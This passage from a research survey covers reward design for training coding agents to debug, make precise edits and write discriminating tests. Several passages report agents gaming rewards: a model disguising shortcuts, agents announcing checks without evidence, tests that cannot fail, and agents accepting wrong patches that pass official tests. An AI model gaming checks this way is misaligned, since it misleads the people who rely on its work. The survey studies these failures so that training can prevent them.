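One method is to train a second model to score the agent's steps. For *SWE-Shepherd*, Dihan and Khan (2026) first scored the steps in recorded runs using rules. The rules rewarded commands that ran successfully, opening relevant files, editing the right file and passing tests, and penalised repetition. They then trained a model to predict these scores, and an agent used it to choose among possible next actions. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agent's average run fell from 15.2 steps to 12.2, but it resolved 51% of the tasks instead of 57%, a difference that could be chance. A more serious problem is that the scores averaged 0.489 on resolved tasks and 0.482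 on unresolved ones, so they barely distinguish success from failure and can't teach an agent much about how to succeed.

Rules can also score a run directly. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, label each action as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. They merge several passing runs of a task into a branching map, then compare other runs with it:

> score = 0.20 × similar steps in a similar order + 0.15 × coverage of the map + 0.30 × orderly progress + 0.35 × similar timing of stages

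This score is higher for a randomly chosen passing run than for a randomly chosen failing run about 77% of the time. Using a related score, Sahoo and colleagues classified 122 of 1,136 passing runs (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes". In 42 of these, the agent repeated similar attempts until one worked, and in 41 it made a partial repair that the tests failed to catch. However, 15 were valid repairs reached by an unusual route. Sahoo and colleagues used the scores to evaluate agents, but if the scores were used as a training reward, they would also discourage those 15 repairs. They could also penalise an agent for going straight to a familiar fault, as experts sometimes do.

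Ozerova and Trofimova (2025), in *TGPR*, instead score each version of the program that a model writes while repairing it. The reward adds two numbers:

> reward = similarity to the reference solution + share of tests passed

During training, a search procedure uses this reward to decide which unfinished repair to develop next. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this method raised the share of problems that a 7B model solved in one attempt from 26.8% to 31.0% on the MBPP benchmark, from 22.4% to 25.1% on HumanEval and from 15.1% to 18.9% on APPS. These gains reflect the search as well as the reward. The reward gives credit for partial progress, but it also favours code that resembles one particular answer. For the `find` bug, it would score the correct patch that goes back to the original command-line argument lower than the developers' own patch.

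Rewarding individual steps can help when the rewards are accurate. In a simple grid game, where a program can calculate the value of every move, Zhu and colleagues found that rewarding good moves made the trained model much more reliable when it had few turns. They also tried two methods for crediting individual steps in a set of tool-use tasks, where they had no exact values, and both did about as well as an ordinary outcome reward. Debugging is more like the tool-use tasks, since nobody can easily calculate the value of adding a print statement.

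### Paying for evidence instead of text

The main objection to rewarding debugging steps is that a model can get a reward for stating a hypothesis or announcing a check merely by writing the words. It can learn to write "I will verify that the pointer has moved" and then make the edit it would have made anyway. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the model similarly learned to disguise its shortcuts.

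Rewarding actions only partly solves the problem. AgentLens labels a test command as verification whatever the test checks, so an agent could earn that label with a test that cannot fail. A training program can do better by comparing the agent's claim about the fault with the known fault. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes one such system, RLocator, which learns by being scored on how well it ranks suspicious code. But an agent can name the right place by luck, without gathering evidence.

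Training could also reward an experiment for how well it separates the possible causes. Suppose an agent has two equally likely explanations for the `find` bug. Either `get_comp_type` has moved the pointer past the sign, or it doesn't recognise signs.

| Experiment | Result if the pointer moved | Result if signs are not recognised | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run `find` with `+2` | Same list as for `2` | Same list as for `2` | 0 bits |
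| Print the text at the pointer before the second call, using `-2` | "2" | "-2" | 1 bit |

For equally likely causes, the calculation is simple. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) uses it to measure how much people learn from each test of an unfamiliar machine:

> information in bits = log₂(possible causes before the test ÷ possible causes after it)

Running `find` with `+2` leaves both causes standing, so the agent gains log₂(2 ÷ 2), or 0 bits. Printing the text leaves only one, so it gains log₂(2 ÷ 1), or 1 bit. The result can be either "2" or "-2" and the gain is the same, so this reward pays as much for refuting a hypothesis as for confirming one. Announcing either experiment gains nothing. (The run with `+2` is still a useful check on the repair.)

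*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to play Twenty Questions with a reward of this kind. For each question the model asked, GPT-5 estimated how likely each answer would be for each of 200 animals. The reward was the expected information gain, which is the uncertainty before the question minus the average uncertainty after the answer. A question with the same answer for every remaining animal got no reward, however good the model's reasoning before the question sounded.

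The trained model found the hidden animal more often, and it also improved on plants, celebrities and countries, which were not in its training. Kriz and colleagues then trained a model on a similar game about diseases and had it question a simulated patient. Another model made the diagnosis from the conversation. In medical specialties outside the training, 90.2% of the diagnoses were right, compared with 84.8% when the untrained model asked the questions. The difference is about five cases out of 92, so it may be partly chance.

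The method depends on having the right list of possible answers. When Kriz and colleagues used a list containing only mammals, the question "Is it a mammal?" earned almost no reward, and the resulting model did worse on other animals than the untrained model. A debugging reward would have the same weakness. If every cause on the list concerned how `find` calculates a file's age, printing the text at the pointer would earn 0 bits, even though it reveals the fault.

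Other rewards use the known answer instead of the list. *CIGPO* (2026) rewards an agent for each piece of evidence that raises the probability a separate model gives to the correct answer. That model stays fixed during training, so the agent can't increase its reward just by making the model more confident. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) also adds a reward for increases in belief in the correct answer to the outcome reward, and does not penalise temporary decreases.

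*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a cruder method, penalising any action whose output the agent has already seen. This would discourage the search loops common in failed repairs, but it can also discourage useful checks. If an agent reruns a reproduction test after an edit and gets the same error, the repeated output is evidence that the edit didn't work.

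Two systems apply the idea to tasks closer to debugging. *DiagEval* (2026) examines failed tests in which an agent clicks through a program's interface. It chooses further checks by how well they should separate a fault in the software from a mistake by the agent, but it does this during testing, not during training. *DataTrace* (2026) asks agents to find the root cause of a problem in data. For each task, it defines the smallest set of observations that distinguishes the true cause from every decoy, and its reward design tracks whether the agent has collected them.

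The same design could work for code with planted faults. A training program could keep one copy of the code for each candidate cause, run the agent's experiment on every copy and reward the agent if the results differ. The agent would have to choose the experiment itself, which requires predicting what the program would do under each hypothesis.

### Predicting what a program will do

Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, trained models to make such predictions. The model reads some code, the current line and the values of the variables. It then receives a debugger command and predicts what the debugger would show next. Suppose a program has stopped at the second line of this function, with `a` equal to 1 and `b` equal to 2, and `sum` adds its two arguments:

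```python
def func(a, b):
    y = sum(a, b)
    return y
```

After the command to step over the call, the model should predict that the program is at `return y` and that `y` is 3. After the command to step into it, the model should predict that the program is at the start of `sum`, with 1 and 2 as the arguments. Beck and colleagues also trained the models to infer plausible inputs from a result, although many inputs can give the same result.

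The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for the main forward commands. On CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, it predicted 66.5% of inputs and, when prompts pointed to the line returning the result, 83.2% of outputs. Without that help, it predicted 77.9% of outputs, compared with 58.1% for the model it started from, which used a different format.

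The model predicted the next line reliably, and most of its errors were in the values of variables and results. Its accuracy also fell as it had to skip more of the run. These are serious weaknesses for diagnosis, which often depends on one value that the program computed much earlier, such as the text at the pointer in `find`. An agent that can run the program should look at the real value and use its own prediction to decide whether that value is surprising.

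Beck and colleagues did not test whether this training helps a model repair bugs, but they call repair a promising next step. Because their training examples use randomly chosen debugger commands, the model learns what a breakpoint would show but gets no practice deciding where to put one.

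## Can a reward for precise edits teach agents to find the faulty line?

Rewarding precise edits teaches models to make much smaller repairs and leave more correct code alone, and they usually still fix as many bugs, or nearly as many. The evidence that it teaches them to find faults is weaker. In the most detailed experiment, a model trained only on test results quoted the faulty lines in its reasoning slightly more often than a model of the same size trained for precision, but edited four times as many lines.

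Edit precision is the share of edited lines that were needed to fix the bug. It depends only on the patch, not on what the model writes about it.

### Measuring which edits were necessary

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) turns ordinary programming problems into debugging tasks with known answers. The researchers built the main set in four steps:

1. Take a problem with a correct solution and a set of tests. The problems come from BigCodeBench, which tests the use of software libraries, and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems.
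2. Ask a language model to add, delete or change one line and so plant a particular kind of bug, such as an off-by-one error or an inverted condition.
3. Keep the faulty program only if it fails the tests.
4. Combine up to four of these bugs in one program, at least three lines apart.

Removing the tasks that at least seven of nine models had solved perfectly left 5,751. A smaller set, PDB-Wild, has 484 tasks with faults that span several lines, nearly half of them in files from real repositories. The model receives the problem description and the faulty program, and is told to fix only the bugs and make minimal edits.

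The benchmark scores each bug in a patch separately. Suppose a program has two planted bugs. A model repairs the first by changing one line, and replaces nine lines around the second without repairing it. To check the first repair, the benchmark combines the model's edit for that bug with the reference repair for the second and runs the tests. They pass, so the model gets credit for the first bug. It gets none for the second, because the tests fail when its nine-line edit is combined with the reference repair for the first.

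> bug recall = planted bugs repaired ÷ all planted bugs
>
> edit precision = edited lines that the successful repairs needed ÷ all edited lines

Here recall is 1/2 and precision is 1/10. The benchmark counts the needed lines by finding the shortest stretch of the model's edit that still repairs the bug. On one-line bugs, a solution can be up to two lines longer than the reference repair without losing points.

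| Model | Bugs | Tests passed | Edit precision | Bug recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | one-line | 75.7% | 71.8% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | one-line | 78.1% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | one-line | 79.0% | 45.0% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | one-line | 76.1% | 39.7% | 71.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | PDB-Wild | 75.8% | 77.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | PDB-Wild | 84.3% | 60.9% | 83.0% |

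DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking passed the tests more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but more than half of the lines it edited were unnecessary. Letting models see the tests and error messages and try up to three times raised their pass rates but did not make their edits more precise. Even Claude Code reached a precision of only about 50%.

*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives an extreme example of such over-editing. A function needed a one-line repair for an off-by-one error, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and code to resample the data. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair.

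Unnecessary edits can also break working code. The benchmark's developers reviewed failed patches that contained some correct edits and found that 39% fixed every planted bug but introduced a new error.

### What training on tests alone does to edits

In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) studied whether rewards for passing tests encourage over-editing. Several of them had also worked on the benchmark. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on the benchmark's one-line bugs, using GRPO with a reward that depended only on the tests. During training, the average edit grew from 3.94 lines to 8.28. At intervals, they also asked the model to debug 200 programs that had no bugs. It left 30.8% of them unchanged at the start of training and 20.5% by the end.

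Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) independently found in *QiMeng-PRepair* that models make larger edits when trained only to pass tests, both in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing hardware. On Verilog, this training raised a 7B model's repair rate from 57% to 68%. But the model repaired only 8% of bugs without editing more than the reference repair did, down from 37%.

In one of their Python examples, a function should round halves away from zero, so 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15. The faulty version rounds them towards zero, and swapping two rounding commands fixes it. The model trained only on tests replaced the whole function instead, and its version turns −14.5 into −14.

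Over-editing doesn't start with test-only training, though. On Zhan and colleagues' held-out tasks, the 4B model edited an average of 15.3 lines before training and 13.8 after GRPO, but its precision fell from 36% to 30%.

### How PreciseCoder scores a patch

The obvious remedy is to penalise long patches. But Zhan and colleagues found that the length of an edit is a poor guide to whether it passes: the correlation between making a shorter edit and passing was only 0.13 for the 4B model. PreciseCoder therefore rewards precision and recall as well as the test result. It combines the two into a score called F1, which is high only if both are high:

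> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)
>
> reward = 2/3 × test result + 1/3 × F1

The test result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the patch passes, recall is set to 1, on the assumption that the patch fixed every planted bug.

| Patch | Test result | Precision | Recall | F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the only bug with one line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Repairs the only bug with a ten-line rewrite, of which one line was needed | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
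| Repairs one of two bugs with one line and misses the other | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Repairs nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feeding this reward straight into GRPO can penalize a long but working repair as heavily as a failed one. Suppose five of six attempts make the one-line repair and score 1.00, while the sixth makes the ten-line rewrite and scores 0.73. The gap is modest, but GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so the rewrite gets an advantage of −2.24. It would have got the same advantage if it had repaired nothing.

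To avoid this, PreciseCoder uses a method from *GDPO* (2026), which standardises each part of the reward within the group before adding them together. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch. In the example, all six test results are equal, so they contribute nothing. The F1 part contributes a third of −2.24, or about −0.75 before rescaling. An attempt that repaired nothing would still get −2.24, because it would do badly on both parts. With six attempts per group, a passing patch always ranks above a failing one if the weight on F1 is below 0.37.

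The F1 part also lets the model learn from more of its attempts. If all six pass, F1 still gives higher scores to the more precise ones, and if all six fail, it gives higher scores to those that repaired some of the bugs. Zhan and colleagues applied both rewards to the same recorded attempts. The model could learn nothing from 65% of the groups of six under the test-only reward, compared with 39% under PreciseCoder's. In most of that 39%, all six attempts had made the same correct repair.

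### Smaller edits at a similar pass rate

Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen models of three sizes on 5,274 tasks and tested them on 1,205 others. They compared PreciseCoder with test-only GRPO and two methods that target patch size. Ke and colleagues' EA-GRPO slightly reduces the reward for longer passing patches, but only on tasks where most attempts pass. It needs no reference repair. RECAP, which Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Refine After Generation*, trains a second model to trim finished patches. The last column shows results on a separate set of 1,512 correct programs.

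| Model and training | Tests passed | Edit precision | Lines edited | Correct programs left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 36.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 | 30.6% |
| 4B, GRPO | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 | 19.3% |
| 4B, RECAP | 38.1% | 59.8% | 2.9 | 39.6% |
| 4B, EA-GRPO | 53.3% | 58.6% | 3.7 | 43.3% |
| 4B, PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% |
| 9B, untrained | 41.2% | 43.9% | 13.7 | 36.6% |
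| 9B, GRPO | 63.9% | 41.7% | 11.9 | 30.7% |
| 9B, RECAP | 47.6% | 66.1% | 2.7 | 44.1% |
| 9B, EA-GRPO | 59.3% | 67.0% | 3.5 | 47.0% |
| 9B, PreciseCoder | 62.5% | 67.7% | 3.0 | 51.6% |
| 27B, untrained | 72.9% | 49.8% | 7.4 | 31.1% |
| 27B, GRPO | 76.3% | 43.2% | 7.9 | 26.9% |
| 27B, EA-GRPO | 77.3% | 77.0% | 2.7 | 44.4% |
| 27B, PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 | 45.8% |

PreciseCoder passed about as many tasks as GRPO with far smaller edits. Its lead over EA-GRPO, which uses a simple penalty on length, was much narrower. At 9B, their precision was within a point, so the length penalty achieved nearly all of the improvement. PreciseCoder's pass rate was two to three points higher than EA-GRPO's at every size, but it had a standard deviation of 0.9 points at 4B and 1.9 at 9B, and the 27B figures come from a single run.

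The table's comparison is unfair to RECAP because Zhan and colleagues used it to trim the patches of untrained models. It raised those models' pass rates at both model sizes. Luo and colleagues report better results with complete repair systems on SWE-bench Verified. They first examined 28 systems, and the median system's successful patches changed 122% more lines than the developers' patches. Higher-ranked systems tended to write larger patches. When RECAP trimmed the patches of four systems, the average excess fell from 242% to 4%, and in almost every setting the systems resolved at least as many tasks as before.

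Zhan and colleagues also trained the 4B model with parts of the reward removed:

| Reward | Tests passed | Edit precision | Lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 |
| F1 only | 50.0% | 70.1% | 2.5 |
| 2/3 test result + 1/3 precision | 52.3% | 69.0% | 2.6 |
| 2/3 test result + 1/3 recall | 57.2% | 52.2% | 3.8 |
| PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 |

Surprisingly, adding a reward for recall cut the average edit by ten lines and gave the highest pass rate, even though recall carries no direct penalty for extra lines. Earning credit for each fault separately may help the model concentrate on the faults. Another explanation is that rewarding recall also discourages rewriting, because the check has to match each part of the model's edit to a planted bug and often can't when the model has rewritten the program.

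### Inventing bugs in correct code

PreciseCoder left about half of the correct programs unchanged, although it never saw a correct program in training. But the prompt said that the code contained bugs, so this figure partly measures how readily a model will disregard a false statement in the prompt. Zhan and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked the model to check for bugs first and allowed it to return the code unchanged. The untrained 9B model then left 71.0% of the programs unchanged, PreciseCoder 73.7% and the GRPO model 51.5%. With this prompt, precision training was only slightly better than no training, and its main benefit was avoiding the harm that test-only training does.

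Full coding agents also try to fix bugs that don't exist. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified after applying the developers' fixes. The agents changed the working code in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the problem first lowered the share of cases in which it left the code alone from 60.5% to 47.5%. Telling it to reproduce the problem and then either fix it or make no change raised the share to 88.5%.

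That instruction also made GPT-5.4 mini more likely to leave faulty code alone. When repositories contained an incorrect repair and still needed fixing, the agent left 94% of them unchanged, up from 77% without the instruction. An agent can therefore hold back more often without getting better at telling working code from faulty code, and tests on correct programs alone will not reveal this.

### Longer faults and real repositories

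PreciseCoder's training used only one-line bugs in single files, but the models also improved on harder tasks. On PDB-Wild, training raised precision by 17 to 20 points and pass rates by 10 to 13 points. The 9B model's average edit shrank from 33.9 lines to 12.0.

On SWE-bench Verified, PreciseCoder-9B resolved 32.7% of tasks, compared with 28.1% for GRPO, 27.1% for EA-GRPO and 25.9% for the untrained model. PreciseCoder's successful patches were 29% larger than the reference patches, while GRPO's were 58% larger. These 9B results are the best evidence that precision training helps a model find faults, because an agent on SWE-bench has to search a whole repository. Some of the gain could also come from breaking less code. At 27B, PreciseCoder resolved 70.8% and GRPO 69.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

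Zhan and colleagues also trained a 9B agent that had five turns to view a file, edit it and submit. It reached a precision of 67.4% and passed 56.3% of the tasks, more than any other 9B model in that setting. But it could not run code, so it could not compare a hypothesis with what the program did.

### Hypotheses in the models' reasoning

The written reasoning offers a more direct look at whether the models had found the fault. Zhan and colleagues counted how often it quoted every faulty line word for word:

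| Model | Untrained | GRPO | PreciseCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 36% | 40% | 67% |
| 9B | 43% | 78% | 71% |

At 4B, precision training seems to have made the model focus more on the faulty lines. At 9B, test-only training did this at least as well, which suggests that the GRPO model's large edits are not mainly due to missing the fault. The count is a rough measure because a model can quote a line without identifying it as faulty. It also excludes pasted blocks of code, which made up 21% of the 4B GRPO model's reasoning and 8% of PreciseCoder-4B's, so it may understate how often the GRPO model's reasoning included the faulty line.

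When Zhan and colleagues gave PreciseCoder-9B's reasoning to five stronger models, the models' precision rose by 4.6 to 12.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, which gained 4.6 points, also passed slightly more tasks. But reasoning from the EA-GRPO model raised the precision of Qwen3.6-27B just as much as PreciseCoder-9B's reasoning did, so this benefit does not depend on the fault-by-fault check.

On correct programs, PreciseCoder-9B wrote 27.6 bug hypotheses per 1,000 words, as measured by phrases such as "maybe the bug is". The GRPO model wrote 10.8 and the untrained model 4.7. PreciseCoder-9B left 68% of programs unchanged in the quarter of tasks where it wrote the most hypotheses, and 21% in the quarter where it wrote the fewest. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the model learned to keep testing possible bugs and to return the code unchanged if it wasn't confident in any of them.

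Their own figures suggest that PreciseCoder-9B may have left correct programs unchanged because it ran out of reasoning budget before settling on a bug. It used all 16,384 tokens on 99% of the correct programs, and when it stopped before the limit, it left only 14% of programs unchanged. Its high count of hypotheses may also reflect repetition, since about half of its sentences were repeats and it wrote its most common sentence an average of 195 times per program. PreciseCoder-4B left almost as many correct programs unchanged with far fewer hypotheses, 10.3 per 1,000 words.

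### Does a small edit show that the model found the cause?

A model that understands a fault can usually repair it with a small edit, but a small edit doesn't show that the model understood the fault. Zhu, Lim and Kan trained Qwen3 models with a reward that penalised edits larger than the reference repair, then tested them on real Java bugs from Defects4J. The 4B model's average edit shrank from 51.9 tokens to 35.3, while the share of bugs it repaired went from 7.4% to 7.0%. The 14B model's edits also shrank, and its success rate went from 14.9% to 14.5%. If the reward had improved diagnosis, the models should have repaired more bugs. Zhu, Lim and Kan call minimal editing a "stylistic preference", and a short request to preserve the original code achieves part of the reduction in edit size without training.

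A side experiment by Zhan and colleagues also suggests that a model can become more precise by learning restraint. They added correct programs to the 4B model's test-only training and rewarded the model for leaving them unchanged. Those programs contained no faults to find, yet precision on faulty programs rose from 30% to 54%, while the pass rate fell from 55.1% to 50.6%.

The tasks require little investigation. The model sees the program and a description of what it should do, but no failing input or wrong output, so it can look for the fault only by reading. It trains on bugs that another model made by changing one line of a correct program. Experts could not reliably tell the benchmark's bugs from those in DebugBench, an older collection, which the benchmark's developers take as a sign that their bugs are realistic. But they also describe DebugBench as synthetic, so the comparison doesn't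 show that planted bugs resemble natural ones.

Real repairs can be much larger and, as in the SWE-bench Pro tasks described earlier, can spread over several files. Here PreciseCoder's reward is better than a plain length penalty because it gives credit for every line a large repair needs, up to slightly more lines than the reference repair used. But it requires a reference repair for every training task, and it can undervalue correct repairs that fix the bug differently. If the check can't match a passing repair to the reference, precision is 0 and the reward is 0.67, less than the ten-line rewrite earns. The benchmark's developers found that when the check failed to recognize a fix in a passing patch, the most common reason was that the model had moved or restructured the repair.

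A short patch can also be wrong. The incorrect `find` patch handles only the minus sign, but like the correct patch, it adds two lines in the right place. If the only test uses `-2`, the incorrect patch passes, both its lines count as necessary, and it gets the same reward as the correct patch, 1.0. The fault-by-fault check can't expose the mistake because it runs the same tests.

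## Can agents be trained to write tests that catch wrong patches?

Training can make agents much better at writing tests that reject wrong patches and accept correct ones, and agents that use such tests repair more bugs. In the experiment that compared the two kinds of reward, rewarding the agent only for correct patches improved its tests only slightly, while rewarding it for the tests themselves improved them a lot. The main weakness is that this training counts a patch as wrong only if it fails the official tests, so an agent can learn to accept wrong patches that pass them.

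### When a patch and its test share a mistake

An agent that overlooks the `+n` form of the `find` bug may fix only the minus sign and then test only `-2`, so the test misses the same case as the patch.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra et al., 2025) measured how often wrong patches pass tests that the same model wrote. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 patches that passed the model's own tests failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 did. Revising the other patches to pass the model's tests added few correct repairs. Another 22 of Claude's patches then passed, but 14 of these failed the hidden tests. In one Django issue, about displaying JSON values in admin pages, the model's test checked only one dictionary. The revised patch passed that test but failed the hidden one, which also checks lists, text and a value that isn't valid JSON.

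*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* reports that wrong patches and wrong tests tend to occur on the same tasks. For each task, an agent using GPT-5 mini wrote a patch and a test in the same run. The patch was wrong in 38.3% of cases and the test in 27.7%. Both were wrong in 19.9% of cases, compared with the 10.6% expected if the mistakes were unrelated. The agent may have misread some tasks and carried the same misreading into both the patch and the test, but this probably explains only part of the overlap, because hard tasks would produce more mistakes of both kinds even if different agents wrote the patch and the test.

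A bad test can let wrong patches through, or it can reject correct ones. To compare the effects, the same researchers gave a repair agent tests from four other tools:

| Test given to the agent | Resolved without it | Resolved with it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the reference patch and rejects most wrong ones | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Accepts the reference patch and many wrong ones | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Rejects the reference patch | 44.5% | 40.9% |

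Only the strict tests helped. The lax ones met the usual standard for a reproduction test but made no difference.

Some systems try to break the link between patch and test without training. CoHarden, from the same paper, writes the test before the patch. It then makes plausible wrong versions of its current patch and strengthens the test to reject them. With GPT-5 mini, CoHarden raised the share of tasks resolved by eight percentage points over ordinary joint writing, though it also does more work per task. RETRACE, from *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026), checks the patch without a new test. A model that hasn't seen the issue reads the patch and describes the problem it seems to solve, and the system compares this description with the issue. For the incomplete `find` patch, the description should mention only the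 minus sign, whereas Schupp's report also mentions `+n`.

### A separate agent writes the test

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, give the patch and the test to separate agents, both based on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B. The system works like this:

1. The test agent reads the issue and the faulty code. It writes a test, the exact command that runs it and a short description of the expected behaviour.
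2. A control program runs the test on the faulty code. The test must fail because of the program's behaviour, not because of something like a missing package. The agent has five tries.
3. The control program freezes the test, so that nobody can change it.
4. The repair agent, which has not seen the test agent's work, writes a patch. If the patch fails the test, the repair agent sees the output but not the test's code, and can revise the patch up to five times.
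5. The control program submits the first patch that passes. The repair agent can also submit a failing patch if it thinks the test is wrong.

If no test fails properly in step 2, the system submits the repair agent's first patch.

A Django task, number 14765, shows what a test can add. A function had to check the type of an argument called `real_apps` whenever the caller supplied one. The repair agent's first patch contained a common Python slip:

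```python
if real_apps:                # first patch: skips the check for an empty list
if real_apps is not None:    # revised patch: checks an empty list too
```

Python treats an empty list as false, so the first patch let through an empty list of the wrong type. The test agent wrote a test that supplied an empty list and expected an error. The first patch failed this test, so the repair agent changed the condition, and the second patch passed.

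In a task from the documentation tool Sphinx, the test showed that the repair agent was editing the wrong code. Sphinx split the type `dict(str, str)` at its comma and printed a garbled description of a parameter. The agent's first patch changed an unrelated parser, and the test's output still contained the garbled text. It took the agent two more rounds to find and fix the right parser. It never removed its first edit, so the final patch worked but included an unnecessary change.

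Separate agents can still misread an issue in the same way, especially if they use the same model. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this and use "independent" only to mean that the agents work in separate runs. They ask the test agent to list other plausible readings that it rejected. But the control program checks only that the list exists, so an agent could fill it in without seriously considering the alternatives.

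### Rewarding tests that tell patches apart

A test that rejects everything catches every wrong patch, so a training reward must also depend on whether tests accept correct patches. Current models often write tests that are too strict. In *SWEPatchTest*, which runs each generated test on many patches for the same issue, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of correct ones. In only 9.2% of tasks, the highest share for any agent, its tests both failed on the faulty code and classified every patch correctly. *OmniCode* (2026) only requires a test to pass on the developers' reference patch and fail on a set of bad patches, so it would not detect a test that rejects every other correct patch.

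Tao and colleagues train the test agent on tasks for which they already have a reference patch and other agents' attempts. The official tests label each attempt as correct or wrong. The training program runs the new test on up to eight of these patches and calculates its balanced accuracy:

> balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct patches accepted + share of wrong patches rejected)

A test that rejects everything scores only 0.5. The reward then depends on these outcomes:

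| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent submits no valid test | −0.2 |
| The test passes on the faulty code or fails on the reference patch | 0 |
| It fails on the faulty code and passes on the reference patch, with balanced accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The same, with balanced accuracy of at least 0.8 but below 1 | 0.5 |
| The same, with balanced accuracy of 1 | 1.0 |

(The program halves a positive reward if the agent took many more turns than its shortest attempt at the same task.)

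Suppose the training program has eight patches for the `find` bug. Four are correct, two don't work at all, and two handle the minus sign but not the plus sign.

| What the test checks | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Balanced accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `-2` | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| `-2`, `+2` and a detail that one correct patch handles differently | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
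| `-2` and `+2` | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1.0 |

The outcome reward described earlier would not distinguish these tests, because it depends only on the patch.

The test agent first imitated 5,000 runs by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and then trained on this reward with reinforcement learning (GRPO). The share of its tests that failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference patch rose from 22.2% to 39.6% after imitation, and to 62.2% after reinforcement learning. Imitating twice as many runs brought no further gain, so the reward probably caused the later improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 87.8% without this training.

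More than a third of the trained agent's attempts still failed to produce such a test. The agent trained only on Python, and its success rate in other languages ranged from 66.7% on Rust to 2.4% on Java.

### Do better tests lead to better repairs?

The repair agent was trained separately, with feedback from one official test. Its reward was 1.5 if its first patch passed all the official tests, 1.0 if a revised patch did, and at most 0.2 otherwise. The higher reward for passing on the first try discouraged the agent from submitting a rough attempt and waiting for feedback.

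Tao and colleagues then combined the untrained and trained repair agents with tests from different sources. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks resolved, averaged over three repair runs that reused the same tests.

| Source of the test | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
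| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

When given tests from the untrained test agent, each repair agent's resolution rate fell by almost four percentage points, because the agent tried to satisfy requirements that the issue did not contain. Tests from the trained test agent raised the rate by about three points for the untrained repair agent and by more than four for the trained one, from 68.3% to 72.6%.

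The full system also used more computation, since it had to write a test and revise some patches. Revision added only 13 turns on average in the 120 runs that used it, but Tao and colleagues did not compare the system with an ordinary agent given the same budget. Extra computation is still a poor explanation for the gain, because the untrained test agent's tests also gave the repair agent chances to revise its patches, and those tests lowered the score.

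Tao and colleagues varied the quality of the tests but always kept the two agents separate, so the experiment does not show how much the separation contributes. Measuring that would require comparing equally good tests from the same run and from a separate one.

One test may also not be enough for larger tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both the tests and the patches, in separate runs, its tests raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 85.7%. On SWE-bench Pro, they raised it only from 61.6% to 62.3%, although feedback from the official tests raised it to 73.4%. The average Pro task has 14 official tests that must go from failing to passing, compared with three in Verified, so a test that covers one behaviour will often miss others that the task requires.

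Learning to write tests may also make an agent better at repair when it works alone. In *SWEPatchTest*, a Qwen3 model trained to imitate recorded repairs resolved 67.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Adding recorded runs of test writing to its training raised this to 69.5%. Using runs chosen because their tests separated correct patches from wrong ones raised it only 0.7 points more, to 70.2%, and doubling the number of these runs raised it to 71.8%. The researchers did not compare these runs with an equal amount of extra repair data, so part of the gain may come from more training.

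### Running a test with and without the patch

In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) first looked for ways to improve an agent's checks without training. They ran Qwen3-Coder-30B, another open-weight model, on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

Asking the agent to check its own work did not help. After each submission, up to three times, the agent received a prompt to assume that the patch was wrong and look for a reason. It resolved 36.8% of the tasks this way, compared with 37.8% in a single attempt without review. Between 78% and 85% of the reviews changed no code. Some of the unchanged patches were correct, but the agent failed most of the tasks, so it must have approved many wrong ones.

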